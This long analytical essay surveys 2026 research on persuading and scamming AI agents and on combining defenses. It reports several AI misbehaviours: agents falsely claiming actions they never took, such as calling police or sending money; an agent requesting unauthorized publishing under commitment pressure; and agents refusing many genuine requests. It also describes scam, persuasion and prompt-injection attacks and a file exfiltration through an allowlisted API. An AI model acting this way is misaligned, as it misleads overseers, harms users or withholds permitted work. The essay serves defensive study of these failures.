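*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) tested whether well-known ways of persuading people also work on models. The study used the seven principles of persuasion from *Influence*, a book by Robert Cialdini, who is one of its authors. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, for help making each of six regulated drugs. For every prompt that used a principle, they wrote a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, drug, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

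Persuasion raised models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, in which the model first agrees to a smaller, related request. An appeal to shared identity raised compliance from 23% to 45%, a claim that others commonly do the same raised it from 57% to 76%, and an appeal to authority raised it from 25% to 35%. Scarcity, flattery and returning a favor each added seven to nine percentage points. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

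The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused to help synthesize and sometimes didn't, so the 35.3% baseline doesn't show how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. They also warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on the wording of each prompt. In their preliminary study, persuasion raised compliance by GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning, from 33.4% to 72.1%. That study included an easier request, so reasoning may explain only part of the difference between the two studies. The newer models sometimes recognized a technique, and one noted in its reasoning that the user was flattering it.

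The persuader in this study was the user, and the models could only reply with text. Boots tested a commitment appeal on an agent that was working with another agent. The first agent agreed to help with a limited task, such as checking a draft, and the other agent later asked for something the user had not authorized, such as publishing it. Both versions of the test contained the same agreement and the same request, but the other agent cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead in only one of them. Citing it increased the rate of unauthorized requests from 43.3% to 96.7%.

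The agent still drew the conclusions its evidence supported, but then asked to do something it had no permission to do. Checking its facts would therefore not have caught the failure, though a permission check outside the model could have blocked the action. Boots tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks, so the effect may be much smaller in the models that companies deploy.

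### The SEA benchmark

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable agents against scammers in November 2026. Each agent manages a person's messages, payments and accounts through more than 30 simulated apps. GPT-5.4 plays the scammer and messages the agent while posing as someone such as the user's mother. In the main test, the scammer can only argue with the agent through messages. It can't change the agent's instructions or plant text in its tool results, so any harmful action is the agent's own decision. The attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorized transfer or leaks credentials.

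The benchmark has 320 tasks, covering eight areas of life with five scenarios each, at four difficulty levels and in two languages. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand, drawing on real fraud cases and advice from anti-fraud specialists. Against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the human-written scripts succeeded 84.3% of the time, while the best set of model-written scripts succeeded 31.3% of the time. A company that tests its agent only with model-written scams could easily overestimate how safe the agent is.

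The levels differ in what the scammer knows and in what happens when the agent tries to check the story:

| Level | What the scammer knows | What the agent finds if it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing about the user | Contacts truthfully deny the story |
| 2 | Basic facts, such as family names | Contacts truthfully deny the story |
| 3 | Detailed records, such as recent medical results | Nobody can be reached, and searches find nothing |
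| 4 | Detailed records | Accomplices answer and confirm the story |

The next table shows the results for the 11 models without added defenses. "Claims checked" is the share of the scammer's checkable claims that the agent checked with a tool, measured on the Chinese tasks. The columns marked "with injection" come from a second run, in which the scammer also used prompt injection. The researchers ran GPT-6 only on the Chinese tasks.

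| Model | Claims checked | Attack success, Chinese | Chinese, with injection | Attack success, English | English, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 13.8% | 16.9% | 42.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.9% | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 14.2% | 36.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 11.5% | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
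| MiniMax-2.7 | 15.1% | 58.1% | 70.6% | 39.4% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5 | 15.3% | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 31.6% | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6.7% | 75.6% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Seed-2.0 | 13.8% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.9% | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The scammer had some success against every model. On the Chinese tasks, its success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B. With 160 tasks in each language, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but some differences between languages are far larger. Against GPT-5.4, the scammer succeeded 18.1% of the time in Chinese and 43.1% in English. In the workplace scenarios, which are closest to the office assistant's job, the scammer's average success rate rose from 31.7% in Chinese to 65.0% in English. The study has no results for people facing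 the same scammer, so it doesn't show whether models are more gullible than people.

Many successful scams began with a request for a trivial sum, followed by requests for larger ones. The agents tended to judge each request separately, without considering how much they had already paid. This resembles the commitment effect that Meincke and colleagues measured, although SEA does not isolate it.

### How often agents checked, and whether it helped

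The agents rarely checked claims. On the Chinese tasks they checked 14.5% on average, and even DeepSeek-v4, which checked the most, checked fewer than a third. The agents had tools to call or message the user's contacts, and standing instructions to verify suspicious requests through independent channels before acting.

Models that checked more were not noticeably safer. Attacks on DeepSeek-v4 succeeded in 75.0% of tasks despite its record of checking claims, while GPT-6 checked only 13.8% of claims and had the lowest attack success. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between checking and attack success is about −0.1. He et al. suggest that GPT-6 resists attacks through general caution.

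Attack success rose sharply between level 2 and level 3, where the agent could no longer reach anyone. He et al. conclude that the availability of verification channels is the main defense. That may be true, but at level 3 the scammer also knows much more about the user and follows a longer script, with five to eight stages instead of one to three. Since the agents checked so little when the channels were open, the better-informed scammer may account for much of the increase. A fairer test would close the channels without changing the scammer's knowledge or script.

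Level 3 also shows that the agents lacked a strict callback rule. A clerk who follows such a rule does not pay if nobody answers the phone. An agent that followed it would have lost no money at level 3, however much the scammer knew, because it would never have received a confirmation.

At level 4, checking could make matters worse. In one English task, the scammer posed as a family member during a medical emergency. DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available channels, accomplices answered and supported the story, and the agent sent $6,550 in six payments. He et al. describe a recurring pattern in which an agent proceeds more confidently after an accomplice confirms the scammer's account. The effect of accomplices on attack success varied by model. A callback replaces trust in the message with trust in the channel, so it is reliable only to the extent that the company has good reason to trust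 that channel.

The agents also claimed to have done things they had not, such as calling the police. For the benchmark, a second language model counted every claim of a completed action for which the agent never used the corresponding tool, and it agreed fairly well with human annotators. Over the 160 Chinese tasks, Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims, Gemini-3.1 made 287 and GPT-6 made 54. Some of these were false claims to have sent money rather than to have checked something. But if the office assistant reports that it has called a supplier, an employee should look for the call in the harness's log before relying on the report.

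### Checking every request, and the cost of refusing

He et al. gave GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 five extra safety rules. The original instructions required the agent to verify only requests it found suspicious, while the new rules required verification before any transfer of funds. They also required the agent to put verification ahead of urgency and prohibited it from entering passwords on outside pages.

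With these rules, attack success against GLM-5 on the Chinese tasks fell from 61.8% to 36.9%, but its false claims of action rose from 187 to 221. He and colleagues infer that the model had learned to talk about safety instead of using its tools. Their figures suggest a milder conclusion, that the rules led to many more real checks and some extra false reports in one language. The share of claims that GLM-5 actually checked doubled, from 15.3% to 31.8%, and its false claims on the English tasks hardly changed, from 130 to 131.

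An agent can also avoid scams by refusing everything, so the researchers wrote 80 harmless tasks, 40 in each language. In these, a real contact makes a reasonable request in a normal tone, and anyone the agent calls confirms it. The table compares results on the Chinese harmless tasks with attack success in Chinese. The last row shows a version of Qwen3-8B that He and colleagues trained against simulated scams.

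| Model | Attack success | Genuine requests completed | Completed after a check | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extra rules | 0.6% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5, extra rules | 36.9% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 100.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
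| Qwen3-8B, trained | 38.8% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 looked safe largely because it refused so many requests, including 45% of the genuine ones. It completed only 27.5% of genuine requests. With the extra rules, it was almost immune to the Chinese-language scams, but it refused more than half of the genuine requests. A company could get a similar result by removing the agent's access to money. Opus 4.6 was also overcautious in Chinese but much less so in English, where it refused 7.5% of genuine requests. The researchers did not test GPT-6 on genuine requests, so attacks on it may have rarely succeeded because it also refused too much.

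GLM-5 behaved differently. Without the extra rules, it completed every request from real contacts but checked first only 10% of the time. With the rules, it still completed 90% of the requests, and it checked first in nearly all of those cases. The model could already make the calls, but it needed an instruction that applied even when it noticed nothing suspicious. The phishing studies similarly suggest that clerks need a callback rule more than better instincts. A written rule still leaves the model to decide whether to call, but designers can move that decision into code.

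Training had a similar effect. In the researchers' method, META-SEA, a scammer model invents scams while the defending model practices against them. The training rewards the defender for checking claims and resisting pressure, and penalizes it for risky transfers. It also includes legitimate requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. On the Chinese tasks, META-SEA more than halved the success rate of attacks against Qwen3-8B and reduced the model's false claims from 120 to 37.

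In a smaller trial with 40 tasks, He and colleagues replaced the rewards for individual steps with a single reward for the whole conversation. The share of claims the model checked fell from 25.2% to 14.2%, and attack success rose from 40.0% to 47.5%. They explain that the model learned to refuse but not to investigate. GPT-5.4 played the scammer in both training and testing, so the trained model might do worse against a scammer with a different style.

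### Adding prompt injection to a scam

In the second run of the benchmark, the scammer's messages also included instructions to ignore the model's safety rules. The effect varied widely across models. On the Chinese tasks, attack success rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Opus 4.6. Over all 11 models, the average rose from 53.9% to 63.6%.

He and colleagues think Opus 4.6 recognized the injection and became more guarded as a result. If so, the crude command revealed the scam, and a sensible attacker would leave it out when targeting that model. Injection also tended to reduce the amount stolen. The average loss for Qwen3-8B fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891 per task, because the agent often paid a small sum at once or refused, so the scammer could not work up to larger requests.

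He and colleagues conclude from these mixed effects that resistance to social engineering and resistance to technical attacks are independent abilities. The results do show that the two are different. Extra rules lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 to 0.6% in Chinese, but with the same rules the rate was 45.0% once the scammer added injection.

Models that resisted the plain scam better usually also resisted the combined attack better. The rank correlation between the two runs is about 0.83 for the 11 models in Chinese and 0.77 for the ten in English, where 1 would mean an identical order. The data therefore don't support the stronger claim that the two abilities are independent.

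This correlation doesn't prove that the abilities are closely related either. In the second run, the scammer uses the same story and pressure as in the first and then adds the injection, so some correlation would appear even if resistance to injection had nothing to do with resistance to scams. To separate the two, the researchers would have to test the same models on injection alone, with no deceptive story. A correlation across models also doesn't show whether one model's defenses fail on the same attacks, which determines the joint miss rate.

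### Resistance to injection in recent models

Anthropic publishes detailed figures for prompt injection, and they show rapid improvement. The success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, and an attacker can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Its statement that the model falls for attacks "more than three times out of ten" refers to an attacker with ten attempts.

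If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% of the time with a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repeated attempts helped the attacker a lot, but less than this calculation predicts, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others. A company therefore can't work out its risk over a hundred emails from the success rate for one email alone.

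The table also includes results for later models. The security firm Gray Swan built several of the tests, but they differ, so only rows with the same test are directly comparable. Safeguards are extra protections Anthropic adds around the model in its products.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
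| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | 1, 100 | about 0.1%, 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

How often attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded depended heavily on the setting. According to figures VentureBeat took from the model's system card, the model never failed in a constrained coding environment but failed most of the time when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker could keep trying. Anthropic reports the numbers for Opus 4.7 and notes that the attackers adapted their attempts.

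Browser agents have improved the most. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in May 2026 succeeded without safeguards, and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on its successor, Opus 5, in 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. An attack that nobody has tried yet could still work, but anyone who judges today's agents by the results for Opus 4.5 will badly overestimate how easily a planted command controls them.

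It is less clear that these models have become equally good at doubting a plausible claim. SEA tested Opus 4.6, which is several versions old, and neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-6 was safe from its scammers. A commentary on a more recent Anthropic system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes that resistance to indirect injection had improved again. It says the relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is that it accepts claims of authorization it can't verify and cooperates with misuse. A scammer who claims that the finance director has already approved a payment would be relying on the model to accept such a claim.

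Skepticism is weakest when the request comes from the user. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into giving the company's coding agent, Claude Code, a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its defenses within the model depend on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. It adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing, and that only the environment can stop such an attack, through file permissions that keep the credentials out of reach and network rules that block the upload.

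## Do the two kinds of defense fail independently?

A company could respond to Anthropic's exercise by putting software limits around its agent while keeping whatever skepticism the model has. People usually justify having several layers by multiplying their miss rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Research on safety-critical software suggests that independence is rare, even between programs written by separate teams.

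### Why some cases get past every layer

Makers of aircraft and railway signals sometimes have several teams write the same program, hoping that one team's mistake won't make the whole system fail. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the evidence on whether this works. In the best-known experiment, from 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Still, systems that needed two of three versions to be right were, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single version.

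Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and another program is more likely to fail on it too. In their model, this happens even if the teams never communicate.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this reasoning to pairs of intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for signs of an attack on a network. It works for any two layers of defense, A and B. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that A misses case *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that B misses it. Assume that for any one case, A's failure does not change the chance that B fails. Over all cases, we then have

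share missed by both = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive if B tends to miss the same cases as A, and negative if B tends to catch the cases that A misses. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the rate at which both defenses miss only when the covariance is zero.

Suppose that half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and that each layer misses 1% of the easy cases and 19% of the hard ones. Each layer misses 10% overall, so multiplication predicts that both will miss 1%. The true figure is

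½ × (1% × 1%) + ½ × (19% × 19%) = 1.81%

The covariance accounts for the extra 0.81 percentage points. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the same cases are always hard for both layers, so the covariance can never be negative. In Littlewood and Miller's 1989 model, different cases can be hard for each layer. If B instead missed 19% of the cases easy for A and 1% of those hard for A, both layers would miss only 0.19% of all cases. Designers would like such a pair, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming that a real system has one without measuring it.

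Software rules and skepticism can miss the same attacks, even though they work very differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the fraudulent requests sent to the office assistant name an unknown bank account and 10% are false invoices that direct money to an approved one. An allowlist of accounts stops every request that names an unknown account but none of the false invoices, so it misses 10% of the fraud. Suppose also that the model's skepticism misses 5% of the requests with unknown accounts but 55% of the false invoices, because an invoice from a familiar supplier contains little to arouse suspicion. Skepticism also misses 10% overall, yet 5.5% of the fraud gets past both defenses, more than five times the 1% we would expect if they failed independently. The protection that skepticism adds depends on how skeptical the model is about requests the rules allow, which can't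 be determined from its overall miss rate.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different layers miss the same harmful actions. It used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database or exposing a password, with 560 labeled as actions to block, 379 to allow and 180 to warn about. One layer was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were LLM judges, which are language models that decide whether a proposed action should go ahead. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (a Haiku, a Sonnet and an Opus). Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person.

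The table shows two of the pairs, with a miss meaning that a layer allowed a harmful action or only warned about it.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted by multiplying | Missed by both | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |

The last column uses a measure that Yang introduces. It gives the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each of them missed as much as the real layers do on average:

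*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the rules and Opus, *g* is about 11.9%, and two independent layers with that miss rate would let through 1.4%. The real pair let through slightly less, so it counts as 2.06 layers. Haiku and Opus together count as 1.32 layers, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent one would. Two layers with equal miss rates that always failed on the same cases would count as one.

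The other pairs followed the same pattern, with the rules and any one judge counting as 1.80 to 2.13 layers and any two judges as 1.21 to 1.57. Judges from different companies still overlapped. When Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, pairing it with each of the other judges counted as only 1.31 to 1.43 layers. Part of the overlap arises because some actions are hard for all the judges, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but the study could not determine how much. Its estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on how it measured difficulty and counted misses.

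A layer's miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the combined defense. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2004 that the two best intrusion detectors may not make the best pair. A company that wants to improve its rules should therefore start with the harmful actions its other defenses let through.

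### How independent were the rules and the judges?

The close match between 1.3% and 1.4% is weaker evidence than it looks. Seven shared misses out of 560 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The result also depends on the mix of cases. They came from three collections, all produced by the project that built the rules. The project tuned the rules on one collection, and added new rules when cases in a second, written later, exposed gaps. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these two collections. They missed 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for.

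This unfamiliar collection happened to be easy for the judges, none of which missed more than four of its 87 harmful actions. Pooling the three collections therefore makes the rules and judges look more complementary than they may be on any one kind of case. When Yang compared cases within each collection, a judge's odds of missing a harmful action were 1.7 to 4.0 times as high if the rules had missed it too. The counts are small enough that this could be chance, but Yang also formally tested whether any association was small enough to ignore, and concluded that independence "was not established".

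A test on risky shell commands collected by another team gave a less favorable result. The rules missed 431 of 558 commands, and the three judges each missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rules and a judge fell about midway between complete overlap and independence, while those of two judges were much closer to complete overlap. In every version of the study, the rules and a judge overlapped less than two judges did, but how much less depended heavily on the cases.

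### When a referral counts as a catch

The table above counts a harmful action as caught if a layer referred it to a person. That is reasonable if the person stops the action, but the study included no reviewers. Of the 560 harmful actions, GPT-5.5 referred 47, the other judges referred between 2 and 17 each, and the rules referred 3.

Yang repeated the analysis with referrals counted as misses, and reports that this reversed five conclusions:

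- GPT-5.5's own miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%, so it went from being the best judge by far to an ordinary one.
- Its misses, which had seemed only weakly related to those of the other judges, became clearly correlated with them.
- The number of cases it added as a fourth judge fell from 21 to 13, because the other eight were referrals.
- Its pairings with the Claude judges lost about half of their apparent advantage over pairings of two Claude judges.
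- In comparisons of a rule-and-judge pair with a pair of judges, the rules gave a statistically significant advantage in all 12 cases instead of 6.

Some of these are changes of degree more than reversals, but they have a common cause. The other judges also failed to block many of the actions GPT-5.5 referred. Counting the referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look more accurate and more independent than it was. The main result held under the stricter count, with 1.86 to 2.09 layers for the rules and a judge, and 1.22 to 1.44 for two judges. A company that reports its joint miss rate still needs to say who handles referrals and how often they stop the harmful ones.

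### Are outside judges a fair test of skepticism?

Yang's judges are an imperfect substitute for an agent's own skepticism because they saw the proposed action but not the email or conversation that led to it. An agent has to judge a request while reading the attacker's story. The judges didn't see that story, although someone who controls the wording of an action could still try to mislead them. They also lacked context that might have exposed a lie, such as a supplier's earlier messages.

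The harmful actions in the study were mostly commands and code of known dangerous kinds. A payment on a false invoice is different because the payment itself looks normal, so a judge that sees only the payment is unlikely to detect the fraud. The study therefore provides little evidence about how rules and skepticism overlap in ordinary business fraud.

Its rule layer isn't typical of strong software defenses either. Rules that search for dangerous patterns can miss a dangerous command if it is reworded. Allowlists and information-flow control don't depend on wording in this way, and their misses might overlap with a judge's more or less than those of pattern-matching rules do. Yang tested neither and suggests measuring such mechanisms next.

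### Layered safeguards under attack

Nobody adapted the actions in Yang's study to get past the defenses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested layers against an attacker that did adapt. They studied jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older open model. These included filters for unusual text, classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model, a separate language model that screens prompts and answers. An automated attack tried to obtain 100 kinds of harmful content, first against each safeguard alone and later against combinations.

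Safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs that did not include the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguards. Any two of these runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that level. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that the safeguards share weaknesses. Most of it arose because some harmful content was easier to obtain from Vicuna than other content, whatever the safeguards were. Yang compares the judges' results with correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 from what appears to be an earlier version of this study. Given the newer control runs, correlations of that size don't show that particular safeguards share a weakness.

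The combined safeguards also did worse than their separate results suggested. The guard model blocked nearly everything in this test, so the researchers removed it to see what the other six could do together. Estimates of how often attacks should succeed against the six differ widely:

| Method | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate success rates | about 14% |
| Counting requests on which all six had failed separately | 47% |
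| Attacking the six together | 57% |
| Attacking the best of the six alone | 65% |

Multiplication is especially inaccurate here because the attack failed 26% of the time even with no safeguards, and multiplying counts those failures as successes for every layer. Counting shared failures accounts for the overlap, but the resulting estimate was still ten percentage points too optimistic. The attacker could search for prompts that worked against the whole combination, and some safeguards changed the text or context that later ones worked with. Adding five safeguards to the best one therefore improved on it by about seven percentage points. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone.

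Together, the seven safeguards also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. This is a failure of non-interference, because combining the safeguards caused new refusals. They also refused 398 of 400 other harmless requests, chosen because models often refuse them by mistake.

Even the guard model's effectiveness depended on the attacker. It let through 3% of the original attacks but 19% of attacks from a different automated method, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort. It therefore isn't safe to multiply a miss rate measured against one attacker by a rate measured against another. The study covers small models and harmful text, and none of its safeguards restricts what an agent can do. Still, it gives a good reason to attack the whole system before trusting any estimate based on its parts.

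### Why an average doesn't protect against an attacker

The joint miss rate is an average over cases, so it depends on how often each case arises. Nature or the plant determines that in an ordinary safety system, but in security, as Littlewood and Strigini note, the attackers control it. In the worked example above, an attacker who sends only hard cases raises the share that gets past both layers from 1.81% to 3.61%.

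An attacker can do much better than the average by searching for particular messages that get past both layers. Suppose that two layers are independent on average and that 1% of possible messages get past both. Someone who tries messages at random will need about a hundred attempts to find one that works. If the layers respond to that message the same way each time, it will work whenever the attacker reuses it. The average is Σ *P*(*x*)*a*(*x*)*b*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is how often case *x* arises and *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are the chances that each layer misses it. The attacker is looking for the largest value of *a*(*x*)*b*(*x*), which can be high even when the average is low. An attacker needs only one of the seven harmful actions that both the rules and Opus missed, even though those seven are just 1.3% of the total.

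Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. They did not test the defenses in combination, so their results don't measure how much harder several layers would be to defeat. But the results show that low miss rates against a fixed set of attacks are a poor basis for any calculation about attackers who adapt.

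If a correctly enforced software rule forbids payments to unknown accounts, then *a*(*x*) is zero for every such payment, and the product is zero however badly the model has been deceived. For permitted payments, *a*(*x*) is one, so the outcome depends entirely on skepticism. The worst case for the whole system is therefore the most convincing request that the rules permit. Removing permissions can shrink the set of such requests but can't enlarge it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that narrowing the set of permitted actions leaves every earlier exclusion in place, as long as the policy's meaning and its enforcement don't change. Adding another judge or more training carries no comparable guarantee, since either might change how the model handles requests it previously refused.

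When the rules are strict limits on permissions, the more useful figure is how often an attacker who knows the permissions can get the model to misuse them. Whether the rules and the model tend to fail together on average matters less.

### The LLMail-Inject challenge

The closest thing to a large test of combined defenses against adaptive human attackers is a public contest organized mainly by Microsoft researchers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to trick a simulated email assistant by writing emails meant to make it send a message its user had not requested. The organizers explained how the defenses worked and gave feedback on every attempt.

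The contest tested each defense separately and then all of them at once. On the hardest task, the email also had to make the assistant leak a financial figure from another message. The table shows the share of teams that eventually succeeded at this task against an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier that looks for injections | 60.0% |
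| Spotlighting, which marks email text as data | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker, which monitors a model's internal activity | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% |
| All four | 16.6% |

Combining the defenses roughly halved attackers' success rate compared with the best single defense. If success against each defense had been independent, the combined rate would have been 4.4%, the product of the four individual rates. The actual rate was higher, which isn't surprising because skilled teams were more likely to beat every defense, much as hard inputs cause every version of a program to fail. The comparison is rough, since teams chose which tasks to attempt, and those that took on the full combination may have been unusually capable.

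In a later and fairer comparison, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on the same 25,323 emails, all of which had made the assistant try to send a message. The text classifier missed 39.6% of them, the LLM judge missed 0.6%, and 0.4% got past both. The classifier caught about 60% of all the emails but only about a third of those the judge missed, so it added some protection, though less than an independent layer would have.

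A more encouraging result from the contest is that emails a detector flagged would have made the assistant send a message about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for emails that escaped detection. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding detection and achieving the attack's goal. If they are right, making an email look innocent also makes the model less likely to obey it. The detector and the model's own resistance would then tend to fail on different emails, which is the kind of negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described. The gap may instead have arisen because participants sent many weak emails just to learn what the detectors would accept.

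For a second round, the organizers strengthened several defenses and added a filter for emails resembling earlier attacks. Nobody in that round defeated the full combination of defenses protecting GPT-4o-mini. The organizers changed too many things at once to tell which mattered, and they also left out the two tasks in which the attacker's email had to appear in the results of a mailbox search.

All of these defenses try to detect an attack or make the model less likely to obey it. None of them restricts what the assistant may do, so it could send mail to any address throughout the contest. A simple allowlist of recipients would have blocked mail to the outside address that every attack had to reach. The results are good evidence that several detectors are better than one, but they don't measure how detectors or skepticism combine with software limits.

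### The missing experiment

None of these studies settles whether the two kinds of defense fail independently. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with and without permission rules under an adaptive attack, but did not vary the model's skepticism. SEA ran its combined attacks on agents given extra instructions to verify requests, but did not test software limits.

A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks under four conditions: neither defense, software limits only, human-style defenses only, and both. Attackers would need time to adapt to each condition, because an attack designed to beat only the human-style defenses may request something the software limits block. The test would also have to count harm done through permitted actions, such as paying a false invoice to an approved account. Without such attacks, the software limits could appear perfect. Each condition would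 also need legitimate requests, since an agent that refuses everything would have a low joint miss rate.

Skepticism is hard to switch off cleanly because developers train much of it into the model. Researchers could instead compare a model before and after anti-scam training, as He and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B, and run both versions with and without permission limits. They could also turn a verification callback on and off in the harness without changing the model. When both defenses work well, they rarely miss the same case, so the test would need far more than 560 harmful cases to distinguish a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 2%.

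## How have real attacks got past both?

No direct test of the two defenses together exists, so the best evidence comes from incidents that companies and security researchers have made public. These can show how an attack got past both defenses, but not how often that happens. In many of them, the software worked as designed but applied a rule that did not cover the harm, and the model or a person took the request to be legitimate.

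### Files that left through an approved address

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that does office work on the user's own computer. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the code can reach only the folder the user has chosen. The user's stored passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. A proxy, a program that relays outgoing traffic, permits connections only to addresses on an allowlist. The allowlist includes Anthropic's programming interface, or API, because Cowork can't work without it.

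An outside report to Anthropic showed that this one allowlist entry was enough to get a user's files out. The attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder, which contained hidden instructions and a key to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The model followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

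Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now prefers to think of each entry as a grant of capabilities, because an entry permits every function that anyone can reach at that address. For example, the office assistant's company might allow connections to a file-sharing site so that the assistant can fetch suppliers' documents. A deceived assistant could then upload the payroll to a stranger's account on the same site, because the rule checks only the address.

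Like Hardy's compiler, Cowork combined authority from two sources. It read the files with the user's authority and stored them with the attacker's. Anthropic's fix is a new proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to the API and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects a key that arrived in a file. It also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic could not put this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program.

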